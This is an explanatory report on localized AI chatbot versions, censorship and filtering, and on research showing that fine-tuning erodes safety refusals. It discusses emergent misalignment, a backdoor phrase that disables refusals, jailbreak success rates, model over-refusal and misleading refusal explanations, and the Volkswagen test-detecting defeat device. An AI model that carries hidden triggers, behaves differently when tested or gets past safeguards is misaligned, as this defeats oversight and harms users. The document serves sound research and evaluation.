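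Apple sells large numbers of iPhones in China but can't offer the ChatGPT features there that it offers elsewhere. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI on iPhones in China. Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to run its own models on the phones, with Alibaba software on top to filter content as the government required. Because that filter would be separate from Apple's model, a hash of the model would not reveal it.

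Apple's rules for its AI features also combined several meanings of "in China". In 2025, the features did not work on iPhones bought in mainland China. On iPhones bought elsewhere, they did not work if the owner was in mainland China and had an Apple account registered there. A visitor from Canada with a Canadian phone and account could therefore use them in Shanghai.

### Open models adapted by countries

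Some countries adapt models themselves instead of asking an American company to do it. The national research programme AI Singapore makes SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, but it makes later ones by training other developers' open models further on regional languages. The fourth generation, released in 2025, includes versions built on Google's Gemma and on Alibaba's Qwen. Two SEA-LION models can therefore be built on models with different safety training, so a test of one should not count as a test of the other.

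Open weights make such changes easier to examine. A researcher can download the original model and the adapted one, compare their hashes and test both with the same dangerous requests. Outsiders can't do this with a retuned ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps the weights of its flagship models private. But the researcher learns nothing about the filters that a bank or ministry adds when it builds SEA-LION into its own product. AI Singapore also can't make people who already have copies install a safer version.

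The UAE is developing its own models while working with OpenAI. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the country presented Jais 3, an Arabic model developed by Abu Dhabi's AI university and Inception42. The Jais platform can transcribe standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries. Inception42 also helps to spread an American model, as OpenAI's partner in the five-year agreement.

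### Local law and state censorship

Developers have good reasons to adapt a model to a country. A student in Tallinn benefits from a tutor that follows the Estonian curriculum, and someone in Jakarta who needs help urgently needs the Indonesian emergency number. Democracies also restrict some speech. Germany, for example, prohibits Holocaust denial, and a company that operates there has to respect that law. A single global version would apply its developer's choices about language and acceptable speech everywhere, so it would not be neutral either.

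A government can also use the same tools to suppress criticism. A filter for Holocaust denial and a filter for complaints about a ruling family can run on the same software with different instructions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, sees value in AI that serves people in their own languages, but warns that partnerships with states raise questions about protecting human rights against government demands. The Preamble also objects that OpenAI has not explained who defines the local values. The February rules limit what localization may change, but they don't specify who defines those values.

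The concern applies to the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the company's programme for governments as "rooted in democratic values", yet the programme's first partner is a monarchy that restricts political speech. Supporters can reply that Emiratis are better off with a restricted but capable model than with none, especially if the global ChatGPT remains available and marks its omissions. That argument is strong for schoolwork and medical questions but weaker for a government chatbot that may present the official position as fact.

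A model with no regional versions can also carry one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that widely used models were less willing to criticize governments that restrict speech. The Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* warns that this could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not the developers intended it. Testers who use the global version as the reference model should therefore not assume it is free of political restrictions.

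Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because open models are becoming small enough to run on phones and dissidents can share versions tuned to their own views. This is plausible for people who are looking for an uncensored answer, but many others use a chatbot mainly for work and would have little reason to install a second one. They at least learn that something is missing if the chatbot marks an omission, but they may never think to check a fluent answer from a model retuned to leave the criticism out.

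## What retuning does to a model's safety training

Retuning a model for a dialect, a country's laws or a political tone can also change how it handles dangerous requests, even if none of the new training examples mentions anything dangerous. Researchers have found this in many models since 2023. The same training made some models comply with more dangerous requests and others with fewer. A company that says it changed only the language therefore can't assume that the original safety results still apply.

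### Why the two are connected

A model refuses to help build a bomb because its developer trained it to refuse. That training adjusted the same weights that hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of the world, so the model has no separate safety part that a company could lock before retuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the parts of a model involved in safety are not linearly distinct from the rest. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) found safety signals spread over several layers, the successive stages of a model's calculation.

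Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, θ, and looks for a change, Δθ, that makes the answers in the new examples more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as making the following sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's request, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. If every example is a polite reply in Emirati Arabic, the sum doesn't penalize the model for starting to answer questions about nerve gas. Refusals can still survive, because the sum doesn't reward such answers either. But thousands of examples in which the model always helps may push it toward helping with everything, which Qi and colleagues suggest as one explanation for weaker refusals. The other is that the model loses some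 of what it learned in earlier training.

A model can also stop refusing without losing everything it learned about danger. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can carry internal information about safety even while giving a harmful answer.

### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, two widely used models of 2023. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, for one pass through the data. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers graded 5.

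| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Retuning weakened refusals most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, so a tester who asked only about bombs could have underestimated the damage.

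Training a model on a narrow subject can also change its behaviour on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect in the insecure-code case to the erosion of internal structures that the model's safe behaviour depends on.

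Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies widely from question to question. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere. They also found that the training shifted the model's internal calculations in similar ways for the training and test questions.

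These experiments trained models on insecure code, which is harmful in itself, so they are a poor guide to how a model trained on the Estonian school curriculum would behave. They may be more relevant to political retuning, if the training examples teach a model to mislead users by leaving out facts. This is only an analogy, but it is a good reason to test a politically retuned model on more than politics.

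### Training in another language

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to an ordinary regional version. They produced 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into eight languages, from Chinese to Irish. They then used the examples to retune six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They examined 357 models, counting repeats and variations.

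The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 dangerous or otherwise unsafe requests on 44 topics. The team ran it in English and in the language of the retuning, after native speakers had checked the translated requests. These are some of the results for the smallest models, as the share of requests with which the model complied:

| Model | Retuned in | English test, before and after | Test in the retuning language, before and after |
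|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After training in Hindi, the Llama model complied with more dangerous requests in English and fewer in Hindi. The Qwen model seems to have become safer in every case, but it also followed fewer harmless requests, so the training may have damaged the model overall.

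Retuning the 4-billion-weight Gemma model in other languages generally made it comply with fewer dangerous requests in English. But the version retuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many dangerous requests in Portuguese as the original had. A regulator in Lisbon who relied on English results could have missed this increase.

The amount of change inside a model was no better guide to how much its safety changed. In five of the six models, training in English shifted the internal calculations the most, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original's safety results. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably reveal changes in safety either. A company could therefore make a small adjustment, confirm that the model is as capable as before, and still have changed which requests it refuses.

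Hawkins and colleagues made all these changes with adapters, which leave the main weight file untouched. OpenAI may also have used adapters for the UAE version. The effect on safety also depends on how strongly a company trains the adapter. With a gentler setting, the Hindi-trained Gemma 3 1B complied with 44.8% of the English requests instead of 76.8%, still well above the original's 30.2%.

Leading commercial models are far larger than those tested in the study. In its main experiments, the larger models changed less than the smallest ones. A limited check with English and Hindi on models of 8 to 14 billion weights again gave mixed results: after retuning, Llama complied with more dangerous requests in English, while the Qwen models complied with fewer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in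 which harmless training on new languages, including invented ones, also weakened safeguards. These results don't show how large the effect would be in a current flagship model, whose developer also has the resources to repair the damage before release.

### National models beside their parents

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, compared Meta's Llama3-8B with two national models derived from it, Typhoon from Thailand and a Nordic model from AI Sweden. They rewrote each of ten harmful requests in 75 ways meant to get around safeguards. Llama3-8B gave harmful output in 15.6% of the 750 attempts, Typhoon in 34.0% and the Nordic model in 70.8%. The Nordic model's rate was about four and a half times Llama3-8B's, although the paper describes the increase as roughly two to three times.

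Ten requests and one type of attack are weak evidence for ranking models. It is also unclear whether the extra training wore away Meta's safeguards or the developers started from Meta's raw model, which never had them. The cause makes no difference to someone in Stockholm using the result, but it matters for predicting how retuning would affect ChatGPT, which would probably start from a model that already has safety training. Chae and colleagues also found no documented safety measures for either national model, so developers who take such measures might produce safer models.

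Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in Thai, *ThaiSafetyBench*, sending 1,954 malicious requests to 24 models. Models with extra Thai or Southeast Asian training were not consistently safer or less safe than their base models. The researchers think the outcome depends on the quality of the added data, including whether developers mixed in safety examples.

Several members of that team work or worked for the business group that makes Typhoon. About 19% of the requests also came from data that Typhoon's makers had used in Typhoon 2's safety training. The model may therefore have been trained on part of the test, which would make it look safer than it is.

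In one test, regional training did no apparent harm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models sort texts into safe and harmful. On users' requests, a SEA-LION model built on Gemma scored 84.2 out of 100, and Google's own Gemma model of the same size scored 83.8. But a model that recognizes a harmful request may not refuse it, and the team included staff of AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION.

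Perplexity's R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retuned to remove political refusals, is a good test case for political retuning because it can be compared with the original. *R1dacted* (2025) tested it on 10,030 questions that R1 censored and found none of the same censorship in its answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares the two models on knowledge, reading and mathematics. Neither comparison shows whether removing the political refusals also weakened refusals of dangerous requests.

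No public study appears to compare two official regional versions of the same leading model on dangerous requests. The evidence comes from small open models and from national models whose training is only partly known to outsiders. It establishes that the risk is real, but regulators can't use it to estimate how often official regional versions are less safe.

### Retuning without losing safeguards

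The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into the new training data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tried this when retuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 safety examples reduced the share of worst-grade answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still above the original model's 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did not help further, with the share at 22.1%.

Other methods act at different stages. Before retuning, a developer can make the original safety training harder to overwrite, or remove examples likely to weaken it, as *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* does. During retuning, the developer can train the model to keep refusing harmful requests as a second goal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* does this with SAFEHOLD, a method designed for models that write code. After retuning, the developer can look for the weights that cause harmful behaviour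 and remove them, or combine the retuned model with the original.

Developers can also retune a model to make it safer in a region. *IndoSafety* (2025) describes retuning Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on safety examples in formal Indonesian. Unsafe answers became rarer in every risk area, and the model lost only a little general ability. The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, although the training examples included neither. This is encouraging for countries with many languages, but such transfer may depend on how closely the languages are related.

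Training on local culture can have a similarly large effect. A thesis summarized in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) reports that training on culturally appropriate answers reduced harmful output from the model Mistral-7B from 71.96% to 3.07%. These figures measure cultural harm, which the training targeted, so a model could improve this much and still become worse at refusing to help with malware.

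### Filters can fail on their own

A company that changes only its filters avoids all of these effects because the model's weights stay the same. Under the same instructions and settings, the model itself will still refuse the requests it refused before. But filters have their own weaknesses in regional languages.

Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models as filters in seven Southeast Asian languages. Scores for spotting harmful requests were 5 to 6 points lower than in English, with the worst results in Tamil and Burmese. Scores were about 36 points lower on requests for content that violates local norms than on general requests. This gap appeared in English as well as in the regional languages, so translating everything into English would not solve the problem. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports a similar weakness in LlamaGuard, a widely used filter whose success rate dropped by 9% on unsafe multilingual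 requests and by 18% on multilingual attempts to get around safeguards. The paper also describes a filter adapted to the region and reports a 97% success rate for it, so companies can retune filters for a country as well.

Filters can be least reliable when an innocent question gets a harmful answer, which is the situation emergent misalignment would create. Tasawong and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3 8B misclassified over 99% of such pairs, often labelling both the question and the answer safe.

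The two safeguards can also weaken together for the same users. Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests in English and the filter misses 20% of those cases, so 1% of dangerous requests get through. If retuning raises compliance to 20% in Tamil and the filter misses 40% of those cases, 8% get through, although neither safeguard has failed completely.

Testers need to know which safeguards were active during a test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1's safety was moderate on its own and much better with a separate risk control system. People who download and retune the weights start from the moderate level, even if the published test they read describes the service with risk control.

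### When earlier test results still apply

The table shows what a regulator can reuse after each kind of change.

| What changed | What a regulator can reuse | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the weights, settings or serving stack | Results for the languages and kinds of request already tested | Local languages and risks that the first test left out |
| Only filters or system prompt | Tests of the weights alone | The whole product, in the local language |
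| Only the rounding of the weights | Earlier results, if a short repeat test agrees | A sample of the safety test |
| Fine-tuning or an adapter | Tests of what the model knows, as a rough guide | Refusals and the whole product |
| A different parent model | Nothing | Everything |

After a model is retuned, earlier test results about what it knows are more likely to still hold than results about what it refuses to answer. Retuning a model on a few thousand Brazilian legal answers probably won't teach it much chemistry, but it could make the model more willing to share the chemistry it already knows. If the original testers found only that the model refused to answer, they did not measure what it knows, and their result is of little use once retuning may have changed the refusals.

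The best way to test a retuned version is to compare it with its parent, using the same requests, settings and grader. The test should cover English as well as the local language, since the Llama results moved in opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues have published their translated version of SORRY-Bench, which testers can use as a starting point in eight more languages. The test should include requests rooted in the local culture as well as translated ones, because Ukarapol and colleagues found that requests rooted in Thai culture got past safeguards more often than general ones. Where people mix languages in everyday speech, the test should also include mixed-language requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites an experiment in which such requests got past the safeguards of GPT-4, now an old model, 40% of the time.

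Testers should include harmless requests, to distinguish a safer model from a broken one, and report each category of danger separately. They also need to use enough requests, because in a test of 440, a rise in compliance from 5% to 7% means only about nine more harmful answers, which could easily be chance.

Even a thorough test can miss behaviour that someone has hidden. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave answers that received the worst grade to 63.3% of harmful requests with the phrase and 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%.

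## What tests run from different countries have found

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's weights or filters can still send the same requests from several countries and compare the answers. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues did this on a much larger scale than earlier researchers. They found that some services refused to serve certain countries at all. Where a service answered, its answers mostly varied less between countries than answers varied between models or languages, and the differences between countries don't show that any company served a regional version.

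### How the largest test worked

The team collected 1,118 statements and questions that it expected models to refuse or dodge. These covered hate speech, politics, religion, sexuality and various dangerous topics such as bomb-making. Many, such as a complaint about a Chinese vice-premier, concerned a single country. The researchers machine-translated the prompts into 13 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and native speakers checked the translations.

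They then gathered more than 700,000 answers from 15 models. They queried eight of the models through their makers' APIs, from vantage points in 12 countries, and ran the rest on their own servers. DeepSeek V3 was in both groups. Each vantage point used every language, so they sent Hindi questions from Brazil as well as from India. This lets the researchers separate the effect of language from that of location.

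The researchers divided unhelpful answers into refusals and evasions. An answer counted as a refusal if at least two of three language models classified it as one. Evasions included changing the subject, burying the answer in warnings, leaving out sensitive details and giving false information. The team identified evasions using two language models and a small classifier it trained on about 31,000 examples.

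These judges disagreed. The small classifier flagged 54% of the answers as evasive, while the two language models flagged 16% and 17%. Two people checked over 12,000 classifications and found the small classifier right in 91% of cases. But the team's definition of an evasion is very broad. For example, when someone wrote that gay people were a burden on society and Gemini firmly disagreed, the answer counted as an evasion because the model had not gone along with the user. A high rate of refusals and evasions therefore doesn't mean a model is less safe, or even less useful.

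### Russia's average and the missing models

Tests run from Russia had the highest combined rate of refusals and evasions, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure may be the cause. However, the averages for different countries cover different models.

| Vantage point | Online models that answered |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, US | All eight |
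| China | DeepSeek V3 and two Gemini models |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek V3 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest combined rate in the study, at 38.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the lowest, at 20.6%. Russia's average included Claude 3.5 Haiku but not GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's online service had a rate of about 30%. If Grok 2's rate was also about 30%, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek and Grok 2 would together average 33%, which is Russia's figure, even if each model's rate was the same for Russia as for other countries.

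China's average has the same problem. The researchers report that models tested from China moderated hate speech 54.5% more than average, but only three of the eight models answered there. It would be fairer to compare each model with itself across the countries where it was available. The team has published its data, so other researchers can do this.

The clearest effect of location was geoblocking. Seven of the eight services accepted connections from Cuba and Iran, then sent a message that they did not serve the country.

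### Working through the India–Brazil gap

The study's most striking gap is within a single model, so the mix of models can't explain it. On statements about German politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or dodged just over 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. If Google had made a stricter version to comply with German law, the highest rate should have come from Germany.

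A two-proportion test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. At each vantage point, the team used 20 statements about German politics in 12 languages according to its formula, or about 240 answers. The test divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in India and Brazil, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the rate in both places combined. With rates of 0.50 and 0.29 and 240 answers each, p is 0.395, the standard error is 0.045 and z is 4.7. If the model's true rate were the same in both places, a gap this large would turn up about once in 400,000 tests. Lipphardt and colleagues also report a probability below 1 in 10,000.

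This calculation treats the 240 answers as independent, but they come from only 20 statements. A model that dodges a statement in Portuguese will probably dodge it in Turkish too, so the twelfth translation adds much less information than a new statement would. The usual correction is the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of answers per statement, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 12 answers per statement and a ρ of 0.3, D is 4.3, and the 240 answers contain as much information as 56 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 4.3, which reduces z to 2.3.

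Using the same statements in India and Brazil makes the result more certain, because a provocative statement raises the rate in both places and has little effect on the gap between them. To account for this, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − fr), where f is the share of statements that both places received and r is the correlation between their rates across statements. The team used the same ten statements at every vantage point and drew the other ten at random, so only half of the 20 are sure to match.

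| Assumption | Standard error, in points | z | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.000003 |
| ρ = 0.1, no shared statements | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| ρ = 0.3, no shared statements | 9.3 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| ρ = 0.5, no shared statements | 11.4 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| ρ = 0.3, half shared, r = 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| ρ = 0.3, all shared, r = 0.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | Below 0.000001 |

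The paper doesn't give ρ or r, so these values are only illustrations. They show that the same 21-point gap can be overwhelming or fairly weak evidence, depending on facts the headline rates leave out. Anyone with the published answers could calculate the actual ρ and r.

The researchers also chose this example because the gap was large. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash from nine countries, which makes 36 pairs of countries, and used 44 combinations of country and topic. That gives 1,584 possible comparisons for this model alone. Even if location made no difference, about five would show a gap with a 0.003 or lower probability of arising by chance.

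Even a small probability would not prove that location caused the gap. The team sent each query only once to limit costs, so the data don't show how much answers vary between runs from the same place. If two runs from India differed by 15 points, a gap of 21 points between India and Brazil would be weak evidence that location affects the answers.

The experiments took about three months, and a company can change a model's behaviour in that time without announcing it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social issues. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing text about Israel much more often. A tester who had queried it from India in July and from Brazil in August could have mistaken this change for a difference between the countries.

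To rule out these explanations, a tester would send identical statements from both countries within minutes of each other, in random order, and repeat the set several times. This kind of test would probably still miss a version tied to the account's country or found only in the company's own app, because the team used APIs and varied only the connection's apparent location.

### DeepSeek's service and DeepSeek's weights

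Because DeepSeek V3 is open, the researchers could compare the company's online service with a copy on their own server. In the results section, they report evasive answers in 26.8% of cases online and 23.2% locally, but in the abstract and conclusion they report the reverse, with more moderation from the local copy.

The results section is probably right. An appendix on reproducing the work also reports the higher figure online, although it gives that figure as 26.3%. DeepSeek also refused or dodged statements about religion in China more often online (41.4% of the time) than locally (about 24%).

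Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the online service has extra safety layers. However, outright refusal rates were similar, at 3.5% online and 4% locally. A filter that blocked answers would probably have raised the online rate, so hidden instructions, different settings or an updated model are also plausible explanations. To narrow these down, an inspector would first need to check whether the service was running the same weights as the local copy.

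### The language of the question

Language made a bigger difference than location in the study's overall averages. Models refused or dodged 33.8% of the Zulu prompts, 27.6% of the German ones and 22.4% of the Portuguese ones. Zulu and Portuguese differ by more than 11 points, while the rate for Russia was only about 3 points above the average for all locations. In the abstract, Lipphardt and colleagues report differences of "up to 60% across locations", but their example compares two languages, German and Zulu.

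Models refused outright most often when prompted in German (13.3%) and dodged the question most often when prompted in Zulu (24.9%). The researchers suspect that models are overcautious in Zulu because they saw too little of it in training. An English speaker and a Zulu speaker in Durban could get different treatment from the same product.

Language can also affect a model's political answers. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

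*State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 Nature paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, traces part of this difference to training data. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that closely matched news written or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

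The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data included little Chinese, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 news articles scripted by the state, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on other Chinese documents had a similar but weaker effect.

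The researchers couldn't run this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in two languages. On their companion website, Waight and colleagues report that human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. They also tested 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the local language. The team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

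The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it makes a good case that state media influence the answers. The researchers believe that the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. It can occur without a company making a regional version or a government asking for one. A person writing in Chinese from Vancouver could get much the same slant as someone doing so from Singapore.

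Small tests can exaggerate such effects. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English, and reports that 15 showed a bias between the languages. Ko's scores support at most 13, because four models had identical results in both languages, including one that failed every question. Ko apparently counted every model with less than a perfect score as biased. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also did the scoring.

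Ko uses McNemar's test, which suits any set of questions that a tester asks under two conditions, including from two countries. It ignores questions with the same outcome under both conditions and uses only the rest:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions the model passed only in Chinese, and c the number it passed only in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the question it passed in English was also one of the five it passed in Chinese. Then b would be 4 and c would be 0, so χ² would be 4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. But the formula is unreliable for so few questions. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, so even this difference could easily be due to chance.

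### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

A chatbot may also use the language of a question to guess which country the user means. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that covered topics such as unemployment insurance but named no country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 answers.

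When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules for 74.5% of the prompts in English and Chinese rules for 53.3% of those in Chinese. All seven models showed this tendency, so it did not depend on where a model came from. Under the same instructions, the models from China applied American rules to 81% of the English prompts.

Wang and Suresh found that, without added instructions, the American models assumed Chinese rules 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English. The 95% interval is wide, from 17 to 65 points, but well above zero. To allow for correlated answers, they calculated it by resampling whole models and whole prompts instead of individual answers.

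A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese how to challenge a dismissal may get a fluent answer about Chinese law and miss a German deadline. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state which country's rules it is describing. The user's internet address alone would not always identify the right country, since people also ask about countries they don't live in.

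### Questions about a country, asked from elsewhere

A model may also answer differently depending on which country the question is about, wherever the user is. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies for this in March 2026. The Board asked about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It sent each prompt five times and received 13,524 answers.

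The models refused 34% of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about the restrictive places, and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places (95% interval 2.75 to 27.1). The interval is wide partly because the thousands of answers cover only ten places, just as the 240 answers about German politics covered only 20 statements.

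The pattern varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of such requests about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones. GPT-5.2 refused about the same share of both, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The figures for some other models need checking. For example, the Board reports that Gemini 3 Flash never refused such a request, but its table on Taiwan shows the model refusing 25% of them.

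Speech laws don't fully explain the differences either. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other places with permissive speech laws. The model may have treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject regardless of its laws. The Board couldn't determine whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the differences.

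Some models attributed their refusals to a general policy against criticizing world leaders, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. A model's explanation is therefore not reliable evidence that its maker has such a policy.

The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, mostly to servers in the US. It therefore tested how models treat Thailand as a subject, not how they treat users there. A tester looking for a Thai version would also have to send the requests from Bangkok.

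### The same behaviour can be less safe elsewhere

A model that behaves identically everywhere may still protect some users less well than others. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,500 prompts covering ten countries, using one local language per country. For each country, 450 prompts were attempts to get harmful help in a local setting. One Korean prompt asked how to forge property records to steal tenants' *jeonse*, a large deposit that many Koreans pay instead of monthly rent.

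Another 100 prompts per country were ordinary requests that contained a hidden local problem. Some problems were matters of etiquette, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they are associated with death. Others could get the user into legal trouble, for example over blasphemy, photography or online speech. Helping a user polish a social media post may be harmless in Chicago but lead to an arrest in another country if the model misses that the post breaks a local law.

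Ten leading models from around the start of 2026 detected a problem hidden inside a larger task in 69.5% of the American cases, 38.5% of the Turkish ones and 37.7% of the Indian ones. Across all countries, they detected the problem 49.9% of the time in these tasks and 83.2% of the time when it was the subject of a direct question. A regulator who tested a model only with direct questions about local customs and laws would therefore overestimate how well it protects people in everyday use.

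Attempts to get harmful help succeeded in 34.5% of the American cases, 52.8% of the Korean ones and 57.0% of those for the UAE. The gap was much larger for some models, such as Grok 4.20, which gave harmful help in 3.1% of the American cases and 48.2% of the Spanish ones. The prompts differed by country, and the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on other models, so some countries may have had harder tests. The researchers also used only one language per country, so they can't separate the effect of the country from that of the language.

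The benchmark also covers 27 models built for particular countries, and some of them seemed safe only because they did not understand the request. Attacks succeeded less than 35% of the time against seven of these models, but four of the seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than refusals. France's CroissantLLM had an attack success rate of 8.0%, yet it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. Choi and colleagues therefore count irrelevant answers separately from refusals.

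## The emissions defeat device: how it worked, how it was caught, what changed

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test and ran the emission controls at full strength only when it detected one. Such software is a defeat device, meaning a part or program that weakens emission controls in normal driving but not in the official test. The Volkswagen case is the best-documented example of a product that behaved differently for its regulator than for its buyers, which is also a concern with AI models. Researchers have since analyzed the code, and Volkswagen has admitted in a criminal case what its managers knew.

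### The official test

In the official test, a car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a machine that holds it in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The American city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators fixed the speeds and the laboratory conditions so that anyone could repeat the test and every manufacturer faced the same one.

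These features also make the test easy to recognize. Hardly any ordinary trip follows the FTP-75 profile minute by minute, and a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to steer. Manufacturers had used such clues before. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which stopped the engine from stalling but produced too much carbon monoxide. Laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, so they missed the excess. General Motors had to pay $11 million and recall the cars.

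Volkswagen's software affected emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that can worsen asthma and help form smog. The American NOx limit for its cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

### How the software recognized the test

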